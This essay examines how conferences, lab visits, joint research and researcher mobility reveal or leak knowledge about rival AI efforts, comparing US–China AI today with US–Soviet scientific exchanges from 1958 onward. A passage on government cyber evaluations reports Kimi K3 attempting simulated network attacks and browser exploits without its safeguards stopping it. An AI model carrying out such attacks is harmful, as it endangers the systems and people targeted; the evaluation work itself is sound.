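# Scientific exchange and researcher mobility as a source of insight into rival AI efforts

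## What scientific contact can reveal about a rival, and what it can give away

Scientists from rival countries meet at conferences, tour one another's laboratories, write papers together and take jobs abroad. Governments use these contacts to learn how advanced a rival is, but they worry about what their own researchers give away. US officials argued over both during the Cold War, when the rival was the Soviet Union, and now argue over them with regard to China and artificial intelligence.

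In the spring of 2026, a group of American and British AI writers and researchers spent nine days visiting Chinese AI companies. At one stop, they questioned their hosts for nearly two hours. In return, they told the Chinese researchers roughly how many GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) the American company OpenAI has for each of its researchers. The hosts' jaws dropped, according to *ChinAI Mood* (Interconnected, 2026) by Kevin Xu, one of the visitors. The visitors also learned during the trip that some Chinese labs split their computing power 3:1:1 among research, pre-training (in which a model learns from a large amount of text) and post-training (which makes the resulting model useful).

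The visitors and their hosts both gained insight into the other side's AI effort: what it can do, what constrains it, what it intends and which norms it follows. Neither got much help in building a model. But the exchange could easily have become technology transfer, the passing of knowledge, equipment or methods that lets the other side build something it could not build before, or build it sooner. Some of the visitors build models themselves, and their hosts were eager to exchange technical knowledge, according to Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*. An honest answer to a question about why a training run keeps failing would have been transfer.

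A rough way to separate the two is to ask whether the information would help a third lab, say in Toronto, that has no interest in either rival. Advice on rescuing a failing training run would help it, but OpenAI's ratio of GPUs to researchers would not. The test is imprecise, because the Toronto lab might well copy the 3:1:1 split. News that something works can also prompt a competitor to start building it, even if nobody explains the method. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese lab DeepSeek, has said in interviews that he decided to hire language-model researchers only after ChatGPT took off in late 2022.

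Both governments fear the loss. Within five days in April 2026, while the group was travelling or about to, a US House of Representatives committee advanced a bill against foreign distillation of American models (training other models on their outputs), and China's planning agency ordered the American company Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a start-up that Chinese engineers had founded and moved to Singapore. Beijing also barred Manus executives from leaving the country. In *Eight Days in China*, his account of the same tour, White (2026) describes two separate AI ecosystems under construction and notes that the conversations in the labs went on as before.

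The hosts' surprise makes sense given how the two industries stand in December 2026. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes a rotating cast of dozens of Chinese labs, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot (maker of the Kimi models), Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance. The American leaders mostly sell access to their models without releasing them, while many Chinese labs publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap staying between four and fourteen months. The larger difference is in chips, and the United States restricts their export to China. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026), Anthropic spent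 over ten times more on computing in 2025 than MiniMax and Z.ai, two of the better-known Chinese labs, combined.

### Four kinds of information

In 1982 a panel of the US National Academies, usually called the Corson panel after its chairman, Dale Corson, examined this problem as it applied to the Soviet Union. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), divides what a foreign government might want from researchers into four kinds, which fit AI fairly well: scientific theory, knowledge of activities and progress in particular fields, information embodied in equipment, and procedural know-how.

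Theory in AI mostly takes the form of published algorithms. In DeepSeek's GRPO, for example, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Many of the labs White visited had adopted it. Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training, began with the researcher Keller Jordan and reached DeepSeek through Moonshot. Anyone can read the papers, so a ban on meetings would do almost nothing to stop such algorithms from spreading.

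Knowledge of activities and progress covers who is doing what and how it is going. Two examples are DeepSeek's headcount of around 300 and White's aside that an unnamed Chinese lab was finishing the post-training of a major model due out within weeks.

An Nvidia chip embodies years of design work, and its owner benefits without understanding any of it. White reports that about 80 percent of Z.ai's computing power came from Nvidia chips and 20 percent from Huawei's Ascend chips, which the lab used mainly to run finished models. Learning that ratio gives insight into the lab, while supplying the chips transfers technology to it. Sharing an open-weight model is also a transfer, though the panel could hardly have had one in mind. The file holds the product of an expensive training run, much as a chip holds its design, and copying it costs almost nothing.

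Know-how, or tacit knowledge, is practical skill that people learn by working alongside others and rarely write down. White found that most Chinese AI engineers had learned their hardest skills at work, not in university courses. His examples are infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training by trial and score), software that serves a finished model to users, and low-level chip programming.

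Insight into a rival is mostly knowledge of one organisation's activities and progress at one time, and much of it is outdated within months. In 1982, American intelligence officials worried most about know-how, which visitors pick up by taking part in research during long exchanges. The panel called this "apprenticing". Someone who learns a technique this way can use it for years and teach it to others.

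Policy did not always match the concern. That same year the Defense Department noticed that Soviet and East European visitors were due at a symposium of optical engineers in San Diego. It warned speakers, some only days ahead, that their talks might break export rules or the terms of their contracts. The symposium lost more than 150 of its 626 scheduled papers, according to the National Academies. All the papers at issue were unclassified, and conference talks are a poor way to transfer know-how.

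A rival may also be unable to use the information it receives. The panel broke a transfer into four steps: a rival tries to get the information, gets it, absorbs it into its own technology, and grows stronger militarily as a result. Many transfers could fail at absorption. In AI the obstacle is often chips, since a method that needs a hundred thousand GPUs does little for a lab with five thousand. The panel had much better evidence of Soviet attempts to get information than of what those attempts achieved, and concluded, with caveats, that open scientific communication made up a very small part of the loss.

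Some technology transfer requires no scientific contact. Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training Chinese models on the output of American ones. The case for stopping a visit to protect technology therefore depends partly on how much of that technology would have spread anyway.

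### What outsiders want to know

The main questions about a foreign AI effort concern its capabilities, computing power, talent, intentions and norms. Scientific contact helps answer some of these far more than others.

Capabilities are the easiest to judge from a distance, at least once a model is public. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. Nathan Lambert, an American model-builder who was on the 2026 tour, wrote in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that Chinese models resembled American ones from three to nine months earlier. The visit did not narrow that range. Conversations can add information about models that nobody outside the lab has seen.

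Outsiders can gauge computing power from satellite images, company disclosures and other clues. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses such evidence to estimate that one large site in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Satellite images don't show how a lab divides its chips between research and training, so the visitors had to ask. Even then, they disagreed about what they had heard. After the trip, Xu called the chip shortage, which American export controls had made much worse, the most immediate obstacle for Chinese labs. White thought scarcity had pushed the labs into cleverer designs and that the controls had failed to achieve their purpose. Both may be right, since a lab can be short of chips and get better at using them, but a policymaker who read only one account would have learned about only one of these effects.

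Outsiders want to know who does a rival's AI research, where those people trained and whether they will stay. Many of the core researchers Xu met were doctoral students on internships of a year or two, with the same access to data and chips as permanent staff. Most had never studied abroad, which is some evidence against the view that Chinese AI depends on people trained in America.

A rival's intentions are harder to judge. Kyle Chan told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most kinds of work) but want to use AI to improve manufacturing, health care and other sectors. Hannas, Chang and Chou, in *Wuhan's AI Development*, describe leading state-funded institutes exploring their own routes to AGI, and founders of several Chinese companies say publicly that they are building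 it. Some of this disagreement may be about words. Analysts who attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai report in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) that Chinese labs use "AGI" to mean a system "smart enough to do human work". An outsider who defines AGI differently will misread a Chinese founder's promise to build it, and a short conversation can clear that up.

Norms are the shared expectations, written or unwritten, about what a developer ought to do, such as which tests to run before a release or who is responsible for harm. They rarely appear in technical papers. At Moonshot, technicians told the visitors that AI safety research was "overrated", and that with so few chips they had little need to study the dangers of superintelligence. Afra Wang, in *Mandate of AI*, attributes Chinese researchers' reticence on larger social questions to an unspoken contract that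 leaves those questions to the state. Informal remarks are weak evidence of how a company behaves, but there may be little other evidence of its norms.

### The price of a wrong estimate

A government that underrates a rival leaves itself unprepared. Hannas and colleagues recall that the United States was supposed to have an uncontested lead in generative AI. Then in January 2025 DeepSeek's R1, a cheap model close to the frontier, reached a public that had barely heard of the company, and American technology stocks lost about $1 trillion in value. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a US congressional commission on China, describes R1 as a model that "surprised the world". The shock owed little to secrecy, since DeepSeek had released R1's predecessor, V3, weeks earlier, with a reported training cost of $5.6 million.

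Overrating a rival also does harm, though the harm is harder to measure. A government that expects to fall behind has a reason to cut testing short and rush out models. The rival sees this and speeds up too, which gives each side more reason for its fears. Overrating is likely with computing power, because Chinese chips perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the software for these chips is unstable and badly documented, and Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

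An estimate of a rival's lag can change a policy decision. Suppose Washington is deciding whether to hold a model back for three months of safety tests. The delay would use up a small part of a fourteen-month lead but most of a four-month one. Those are the longest and shortest gaps Epoch AI has recorded since 2023. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, instead puts the difference in performance at around 3 percent, which cannot be converted into months and sounds negligible.

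Observers can both overrate and underrate the same model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 surprised Silicon Valley in July 2026 and came third in a world ranking of model intelligence, according to the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Government testers at CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then examined its hacking skills in the *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to conquer, K3 got to step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, so anyone relying on the ranking alone would have overrated it as a hacker. But K3 also finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which the average does not show, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

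### Four channels

Contact between researchers takes four main forms, which differ mainly in how long people spend on the same work. At a conference, contact may be a talk and a ten-minute conversation in a corridor, which suits theory and news of progress. That news can be useful. The Asia Society's analysts, for example, returned from Shanghai reporting that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and plans to keep its models open-weight. Academic conferences have become less attractive, though. People at more than one Chinese lab told Xu that going to them for ideas had become a waste of time because their review schedules lag far behind the research.

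A visit of hours or days can show how a lab runs, or at least how its managers want it to look, but visitors pick up little know-how unless they stay and work there.

Joint research keeps people working on the same code and data for months, and substantial know-how begins to pass between them. The arguments for and against contact are both strongest at this point. The Quincy Institute's *China's Evolving Strategy for International Science and Technology Cooperation*, a brief in favour of engagement, warns that if China becomes the centre of world science, Americans will have less insight into coming advances. It also describes a Chinese state that values cooperation chiefly for what it adds to national capability.

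Researchers who move between countries carry the most knowledge. Those who go home after years in an American lab take what they learned with them, while those who stay can explain to colleagues how the labs back home work. White found returnees working alongside home-trained engineers on Chinese teams and keeping up the link to research abroad. Meanwhile, the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, with most of the drop in the last year, according to The Next Web's (2026) report on Stanford University's AI Index. If Chinese scholars account for much of that fall, American labs will have fewer people with firsthand knowledge of Chinese labs.

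## How Washington weighed scientific visits with the Soviet Union

From 1958, American officials decided visit by visit which Soviet scientists to let into American laboratories and what to ask for in return. Some of the people close to this work described it in the CIA's classified journal, where two of them disagreed about whether the visits benefited the United States. The CIA has since made the articles public.

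### From Geneva to the 1958 agreement

The two countries had almost no contact at first. In 1953, forty-three American tourists visited the Soviet Union, and no American had studied at a Soviet university since 1936, according to *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* (1976) by Robert Byrnes, a historian who helped organise the exchanges on the American side.

In mid-1955 the leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France met in Geneva and discussed wider contacts. Western governments wanted multilateral arrangements, but the Soviet Union preferred to deal with each country separately, according to the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004). Visits began before the governments had reached any agreement. A Soviet farm delegation toured Iowa cornfields that year, and the White House asked the CIA for all the intelligence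 it had obtained from the visitors.

Several American scientists also received private invitations to the Soviet Union. According to the CIA's mid-1970s *Informal History*, they happened to be sources of the agency's Contact Division, the office that collected information from American citizens. The division's chief saw a chance to learn about the Soviet Union. He asked for an official statement approving such trips, because the scientists feared that people at home would hold them against them.

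In June 1956 President Eisenhower approved NSC 5607, a National Security Council directive that authorised an exchange programme. As safeguards, the intelligence agencies would advise the State Department on proposed exchanges and collect information from Americans who took part, and the FBI would guard against Soviet spying.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first exchange agreement on 27 January 1958, after three months of negotiation, and renewed it about every two years until 1973. It covered science, technology, education, culture and sport. Moscow mainly wanted technology, while Washington wanted Soviet citizens to see American culture and hear American news. According to the National Research Council, Washington often withheld approval of technical visits until Moscow gave way on cultural ones. It in effect traded access to American laboratories for the entry of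 American exhibitions and magazines into the Soviet Union.

American scientists were in no hurry to join the exchanges. Most of them, Byrnes writes, thought that the United States led in most sciences and that they could already learn as much from journals as Soviet secrecy would allow. Few knew Russian. Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, disliked the idea that a scientist should need an organisation's permission to travel. He did not sign an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences until July 1959, fifteen months after he first visited Moscow to discuss it. The agreement let each side send twenty prominent scientists over two years to lecture and observe, eighteen more each year for one-month surveys, and a few specialists for longer research. A separate agreement that November covered atomic energy.

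### How a proposal became a decision

The procedure for vetting visits had taken shape by 1958. That year Guy Coriden, a CIA officer and executive secretary of the vetting committee, explained it to his colleagues in *The Intelligence Hand in East-West Exchange Visits*.

Proposals for visits came from many sources. The Soviet Academy might nominate a physicist, the Soviet embassy might ask for a factory tour, or an American professor might invite someone he had met at a conference in Europe. Some private hosts caused trouble by making elaborate plans for their Soviet guests without checking whether the State Department was already negotiating a visit in the same field.

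The interagency committee then considered the proposal. The committee changed its name several times and ended up as the Interagency Intelligence Advisory Group on Exchanges, but its work stayed the same. Its members came from the State Department, the armed services, the CIA, the FBI and the Atomic Energy Commission. The Commerce Department, which controlled exports of technical data, joined in 1959. The CIA ran the committee from its Contact Division because it saw the exchanges mainly as a way to collect information.

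For each visit, the committee gave the State Department an intelligence opinion estimating what the United States stood to gain and lose in technology and intelligence. The committee also suggested exchanges for Washington to propose, after finding that a shortage of approved American topics tilted the programme towards Soviet ones.

From 1963 the armed services sent a separate "military security opinion" through the same office. It covered only whether the visitor's itinerary would bring him into contact with a project under a Defense Department contract. A tour of laboratories with no such contracts would pass this check even if the committee thought the Soviet side would gain far more from it.

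The State Department made the decision, weighing this advice against foreign policy and propaganda considerations. It could refuse a visit, shorten it or leave it pending. A Soviet visitor also needed a waiver under the immigration law of 1952, and the State Department consulted the Defense Department before recommending one.

The State Department approved most of the Soviet scholars nominated to the academic programme. Between 1958 and 1969 it turned down 47 of 457, according to Byrnes. It refused another 17 of about 250 in the following years, all because their fields were close to national security. In many such cases an American would have needed a security clearance to do the same work. The department also refused visitors when the Soviet government was not keeping its commitments elsewhere. For example, it rejected a nuclear specialist nominated to the academic programme after the Soviet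 government had let an exchange on nuclear energy lapse. American universities turned away another 39 nominees, nearly all because no professor could supervise their proposed work, such as building railway engines.

### Bargaining over access

Reciprocity meant granting a Soviet visitor access only in return for comparable access for an American. Coriden's committee hoped to use it to reach places that no American had seen, and Americans did get into several new installations. When Moscow refused a request, they learned that it considered the place sensitive.

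Soviet negotiators repeatedly tried to get their specialists into advanced American plants without opening their own. They first proposed simple swaps with loose itineraries. Coriden thought they hoped to plan their own route after arriving, while keeping visiting Americans busy with social events and guided tours. When Washington resisted, they asked to attend American conferences and tour laboratories afterwards, and offered the usual tourist route in exchange. Next they proposed stays of three to six months, long enough to pick up know-how. They dropped that idea when the Americans named fields other than the ones Moscow wanted.

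By 1958 the Soviets had begun to negotiate amicably for months and then accept only part of an American proposal at the last minute, so Washington had to settle for less than it had asked for or throw away elaborate plans. Coriden warned that these manoeuvres were less clear, and perhaps less deliberate, than they seemed when described.

Moscow also feared leaks. Some itineraries took six months to negotiate. Coriden attributed this to a conflict between Soviet officials who wanted Western technology and security officers who did not want foreigners near Soviet sites. Soviet delegations insisted on bringing their own interpreters, and the authorities repeatedly warned citizens about talking freely to Western visitors. In Coriden's judgement, the security officers had more power and could block exchanges from which Soviet engineers would have learned something.

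Byrnes shows how reciprocity worked in individual cases. In 1961 the Soviet education ministry rejected an American nuclear physicist and then nominated two of its own. The committee of American universities that ran the academic programme offered to take both if Moscow would accept an American the following year. When it got no answer, it turned them down. The next year Moscow placed every American nominee, though Byrnes does not show that the refusal was the reason. In 1963 the committee answered three Soviet refusals with three of its own, and none of the six scholars travelled. In 1965 it offered to take a Soviet specialist in mathematical economics if Moscow would take an American in the same field, and Moscow agreed. Moscow refused a similar American offer in 1969.

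Exchanging equal numbers of scholars did not guarantee the two countries equal access to research. The 1958 agreement placed young Americans in Soviet universities, but most Soviet basic research took place in the institutes of the Academy of Sciences, over which the education ministry had little influence. Soviet scholars went to American universities, where they found the research they had come for. A 1962 proposal would have shut out scholars from Soviet institutes that were closed to Americans, but the universities would not support it. A swap between university AI groups today could be similarly unequal, since much of the know-how is in companies.

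### Wylie's case against the visits

Many Americans distrusted scientific exchange with the Soviet Union. In a Louis Harris poll of December 1963, 69 percent approved of exchanging young scholars, but only 34 percent favoured exchanging scientists and engineers.

Amos Wylie's *Unfair Exchange* (1962) was the most forceful version of the argument inside government. Wylie wanted to stop visits in fields related to new weapons, and he began with a visit by Yuri Popov, a laser physicist at the Lebedev Institute of Physics in Moscow. Popov's programme included research at Harvard and visits to MIT, Columbia, Caltech and the University of California.

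Wylie quotes two Americans who had met Popov. Popov told one, an electrical engineering professor who had hosted him for a week, that the institute had a ruby laser and that he was fascinated by an American one that could burn through six razor blades. The professor gathered that the Soviet laser could not do this. Popov told the other, a physicist, over dinner that he wanted to buy a complete American laser and American ruby crystals, which he considered better than Soviet ones. He also boasted that Soviet scientists could buy all the technical information they needed in the United States, meaning publications on open sale.

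Wylie considered this a loss. But the two reports also show that Popov's institute had at least one ruby laser, apparently weaker than the best American ones, and that Soviet crystals were poor. Wylie does not count any of this information as an American gain. His fears also depended on the professor's forecast that a laser might be able to destroy an intercontinental missile in flight within five years, and no such weapon appeared in that time.

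Wylie generalized from this case, starting from the premise that Moscow would let a scientist travel only if the visit served Soviet aims, so Americans had to treat each visitor as an agent with instructions. Byrnes, who dealt with hundreds of Soviet scholars, thought that only two or three were clearly KGB agents, and several told him that the ministry had nominated them without their knowledge. Wylie's argument could still hold, because a scientist who was not a spy might still have to report what he saw. Zhuk (2013), in *Academic Détente*, notes that Soviet intelligence and American federal agencies both monitored the visitors.

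Wylie also held that Soviet visitors were well prepared to learn. He said they read English, worked in fields where the United States was ahead, and were often senior people labeled "students". He gives the example of Oleg Roman, who ran a laboratory of thirty or forty people at home and came on a student exchange to study powder metallurgy at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. The claim about an American lead was weaker in Popov's field, since two physicists from his institute, Nikolay Basov and Aleksandr Prokhorov, shared the 1964 Nobel Prize for the work behind the laser.

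American visitors chose for themselves whether to go. Most spoke no Russian, and they saw only what their hosts wanted them to see. Their Soviet colleagues could be executed for disclosing state secrets. Some American scientists declined to help their government afterwards. Wylie quotes an MIT biologist who had refused to answer a CIA officer's questions about foreign research.

Wylie concluded from this that visits in lasers, computers, nuclear physics and similar fields probably benefited the Soviet Union. He thought anyone who wanted to continue them should prove, with specific evidence, that most had brought the United States a net gain. He had never seen an evaluation that did so.

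He also answered the objection that a visitor learns little beyond what is in print, arguing that each visit left the Soviets better able to use the literature. Four years earlier, Coriden had similarly reported that Soviet specialists had read about some Western methods and covered them thoroughly in print, but seemed to adopt them only after seeing them in use. If that is right, a visit to a laboratory that publishes everything can still transfer technology, because it helps visitors absorb what they have read.

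### McGrath's reply and the computing requests

James McGrath replied in 1963 in *The Scientific and Cultural Exchange* and conceded most of Wylie's facts. He cited the interagency committee's annual report, in which the committee acknowledged that the Soviets might have made a slight net gain from scientific exchanges. In atomic energy, however, the committee judged that carefully negotiated exchanges had favoured the United States.

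McGrath answered that officials had to judge the programme as a whole. Washington could not have obtained the cultural exchanges without the scientific ones. In four years, 7,000 Americans and Soviets had taken part in over 615 projects. About 35,000 American tourists had visited the Soviet Union, while 1,200 Soviet tourists had visited the United States, and McGrath considered access to so much Soviet territory an intelligence gain. He added that American officials kept Soviet visitors away from applied research as far as they could, and that tighter limits would provoke retaliation and might end the exchanges.

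McGrath never supplied the evidence Wylie had asked for. The annual estimate of net intelligence advantage left out the cultural exchanges, so nobody had measured the benefits he relied on most. But he did point out that Wylie's proposed ban on weapons-related visits would be hard to contain, because almost any scientific field has some connection with weapons.

The disagreement is about whether Moscow would have kept the rest of the programme going if Washington had closed the sensitive fields. Moscow cared most about technology, which supports McGrath. But Byrnes says that the Soviet government never protested when the State Department refused visas in sensitive fields, presumably because it understood the reasons. Washington could probably have refused more visits than McGrath thought, though not all visits in a whole list of sciences.

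To show that the vetting worked, McGrath described a run of Soviet requests about computing in 1962.

| Soviet request | What the State Department did |
|---|---|
| Two scientists to spend two months at New York University's computing centre | Held up the visit to review reciprocity, and had still not approved it when McGrath wrote |
| A student to attend the Western Joint Computer Conference in Los Angeles | Refused |
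| A. V. Petrosian, a "scientific worker" from Yerevan, to study computer technology at the University of Illinois | Took no action while it examined reciprocity |
| An education delegation to add IBM's Rochester site to its tour | Refused, and told the embassy to send such requests to the department, not to companies |
| M. M. Golansky, an economist, to tour places that used computers in economic planning | Cut the tour to a few eastern university centres doing unclassified research |

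The department handled each request separately in its dealings with Moscow, but officials inside the government treated the requests as one campaign because Soviet negotiators had just refused to include automation specialists in the 1962–63 agreement. Golansky is the only one of the five applicants whom McGrath reports as getting even part of what he wanted, despite his record of involvement with Soviet intelligence. McGrath doesn't explain why, but an outright refusal may have been awkward because Golansky was already coming to the United States as the guest of an American scholarly body.

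Taken together, the requests also suggested to Washington that Moscow badly wanted help with computers and hoped to use them to plan its economy. This added to what an American delegation had seen of Soviet computing in 1959. An official who saw only the student's application for a conference would have learned almost nothing. AI companies that answer visit requests on their own, without comparing them, could miss a similar pattern.

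### The summit agreements of 1972 and 1973

Controlling visits one by one became harder when President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev made scientific cooperation part of détente, their attempt to ease relations. At summits in Moscow in May 1972 and Washington in June 1973, the two governments signed eight agreements, one each on the environment, medicine, space, science and technology, agriculture, the oceans, transport and atomic energy. Most ran for five years, and each could include delegations, joint symposia, long stays by scientists and exchanges of technology.

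A different American agency ran each agreement, and the State Department went from directing visits to monitoring them. The science and technology agreement had twelve or thirteen topics. One of them, energy, had eight or nine subtopics, each with a working group that could include people from government, universities and companies. According to the CIA history, officials argued for two and a half years about how to run the exchanges before they signed the 1958 agreement. They argued about how to run these later exchanges only after signing the agreements.

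The agreements produced many meetings but, at first, little joint work. According to Graham's *Aspects of Sharing Science and Technology* (1974), the two governments had made them for the sake of détente and had not given them specific content. About 150 scientists attended working-group meetings in 1973, but Byrnes found that three years after the signing only one American had begun research in the Soviet Union under the science and technology agreement. There was little chance for know-how to pass in either direction. Later opinion remained divided. In *Science, Technology and Superpowers*, Carey reviewed a 1986 evaluation of that agreement's ten years and wrote that it raised the old question of whether the glass was half full or half empty.

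### What the scientists brought home

In 1977 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Carl Kaysen of Princeton reviewed the academy's exchanges with its Soviet counterpart, surveying more than 100 Americans who had taken part. According to a National Research Council summary, the panel found that the scientific benefits to the United States had been substantial, but it put more value on less tangible ones, such as keeping up with new developments in Soviet science. The aims it listed included staying continually aware of what Soviet scientists could do and how Moscow divided resources among fields. Outsiders now want to know similar things about foreign AI labs.

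The panel thought that Americans had probably taught their Soviet colleagues more than they had learned from them, though it expected the exchange to become more equal. It worried little about leaks of sensitive technology because the programme dealt with basic research. These views probably lean towards approval, since they came from people who had chosen to go and were collected by the academy that ran the programme. Five years later the Corson panel also thought that little leaked through open science, but it reported that Moscow had sometimes given exchange scientists information-gathering tasks outside their agreed fields. Outside critics wanted tighter control, and in 1986 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called for a committee reporting to Congress that would assess the risks before any new scientific exchange began.

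According to Byrnes, Americans benefited in mathematics and basic physics, learned from Soviet research on high blood pressure, immunology and blood diseases, and came back with a realistic view of Soviet science, including its weaknesses. He thought that what scholars learned by working together mattered much more than the articles they produced. Fusion research supports this view. Western physicists accepted the results of the Soviet tokamak, a doughnut-shaped fusion machine, only after a British team took its own instruments to Moscow in 1969. Soviet scientists gained knowledge of electronics, oil drilling, biochemistry and business management. American scientists agreed, he says, that the Soviet Union learned far more from them than they did from it.

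That comparison is partly a result of whom each country sent. All 29 Soviet participants in the main academic programme in 1969–70 were scientists, but only about a tenth of the Americans who went between 1958 and 1975 were. Most of the rest studied Russian history, literature or politics, so they could explain the Soviet Union but were less able than the Soviet visitors to bring back technology. *A Balance Sheet for East-West Exchanges* (1980), from IREX, the board that ran the programme after 1968, includes a paper arguing that the exchange was neither unbalanced nor unfair, because each side chose whom to send.

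Even so, the Americans learned least about the subjects that mattered most to Washington. Between 1958 and 1969 Moscow rejected 55 of the 390 young American scholars nominated, and Byrnes found that it mainly objected to politically sensitive topics. It turned away five of the twelve Americans who wanted to study the Soviet economy, while American universities accepted all 26 Soviet economists with similar interests. Moscow admitted no one to study how the Communist Party or the central government worked. American scholars learned which topics Moscow would refuse and stopped proposing them. By 1975 nobody had applied to study Stalin's purges or the lives of Soviet leaders.

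## What can be learned about a foreign AI lab without meeting its staff

In 1958 many American scientists saw little point in visiting Soviet laboratories when they could read the journals. This objection is stronger for Chinese AI labs today, because they publish much more than Soviet institutes did. They release downloadable models, describe them in technical papers and post detailed job ads. A visit or any other contact is useful only for what it adds to these public sources. For example, a visitor who learns that a lab uses Nvidia chips has added nothing if the lab's careers page already mentions them.

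### Technical papers

Technical papers are usually the best public source on how a lab designed and trained a model, but they often leave out the hardware. *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, by Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open-weight models, found no signs of the chips behind at least 40 percent of top models. Z.ai was the only notable lab whose training documents mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. Reporters have often written that DeepSeek trains on them too, but DeepSeek's technical reports do not mention it.

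An analyst can sometimes work out what a paper omits. Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, disclosed in 2026 that it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. It did not name the chip but said that each one had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, used this to rule out Huawei's newer chips, which have more memory, and concluded that Meituan probably used the older Ascend 910B or something similar.

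Cunningham then estimated the size of the training run. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word), and it learned from about 35 trillion tokens. Multiplying active parameters by tokens and then by six, a standard rule of thumb, gives about 10²⁵ calculations. He assumed that the chips ran at 30 percent of their theoretical speed, allowed for breakdowns, and estimated that the run took about 33 days on 50,000 chips.

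Meituan has not published the run's actual duration, failure rate or chip utilization, so outsiders cannot tell how efficient it was. Cunningham also warns that a final training run may account for a fifth or less of a model's total computing. The rest goes to trial versions, data experiments and post-training, and outsiders learn little about these.

### Independent tests of Chinese models

Open weights allow a foreign government to test a model without its developer's help. CAISI ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro on Nvidia chips in the cloud. It first checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores.

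CAISI combined the results of many tests using a method borrowed from school examinations. The method gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ. The chance that the model answers correctly is σ(θ − δ), where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting this formula to 35 models and 16 sets of questions puts every model on one scale. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task.

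On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind the best American models, while CAISI estimated a gap of eight months. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 were close on competition mathematics, scoring 97 and 100 percent on one test. But on a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. A developer has little opportunity to train for questions it has never seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide to general ability.

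CAISI belongs to a government that has an interest in its results. When its parent agency, NIST, announced a test of earlier DeepSeek models in 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said it was clear that "American AI dominates". CAISI's scores for V4 Pro deserve more trust than that remark, partly because it committed to a set of tests before seeing the results. Politics can also delay publication. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI*, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months.

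News reports can also make a ranking sound broader than it is. Gordon (2026), in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*, reported that the website Arena.AI had put Moonshot's Kimi K3 ahead of every other model. Axios reported more narrowly, in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), that K3 beat its American rivals at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see) and tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a general text ranking. UK AISI and CAISI asked K3 to write working attacks on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's software. It never gained full control of the target, whereas the best American models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. However, Moonshot had not yet released the weights, and the way it hosted the model restricted the testers to a few evaluations.

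None of these tests can measure a model that a lab has not released.

### What 1,604 job advertisements revealed

Job postings give outsiders some information about a lab's work, because a company has to describe a job to hire for it. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) examined openings at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, a study for Epoch AI. For the comparison with American labs, they took a snapshot of the companies' careers sites on 23 June 2026.

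Wu and colleagues found that Chinese labs still rely on Nvidia. ByteDance, for instance, advertised for an engineer to use Nvidia's CUDA programming tools to speed up the software that runs its main language model. But another of its advertisements gave priority to people who knew the chips of Huawei or Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker. Z.ai boasted to applicants that it had trained an image model entirely on Chinese chips, though that model is probably 10 to 100 times smaller than its largest. Wu and colleagues' best guess is that labs often use Chinese chips to run finished models but rarely to pre-train large ones.

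The postings also revealed plans for computing power. MiniMax was hiring people to help build its own data centres, and Moonshot wanted someone to combine rented computing power with its own. About 93 percent of the postings that gave a location were for jobs in Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai.

American labs asked for an average of 5.5 years of work experience, and Chinese labs for 1.6. The Chinese figure is low partly because the study counted advertisements aimed at students as requiring no experience. Among Chinese postings that state a number, the average is 3.4 years, which cuts the gap from 3.9 years to 2.1. Part of the remaining gap may come from institutional differences rather than a different view of young researchers. The Chinese government urges universities to treat campus recruitment as the main route into work, while an American company that favoured new graduates might break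 employment law. The postings show that Chinese labs hire young people, but not how much computing power those recruits get.

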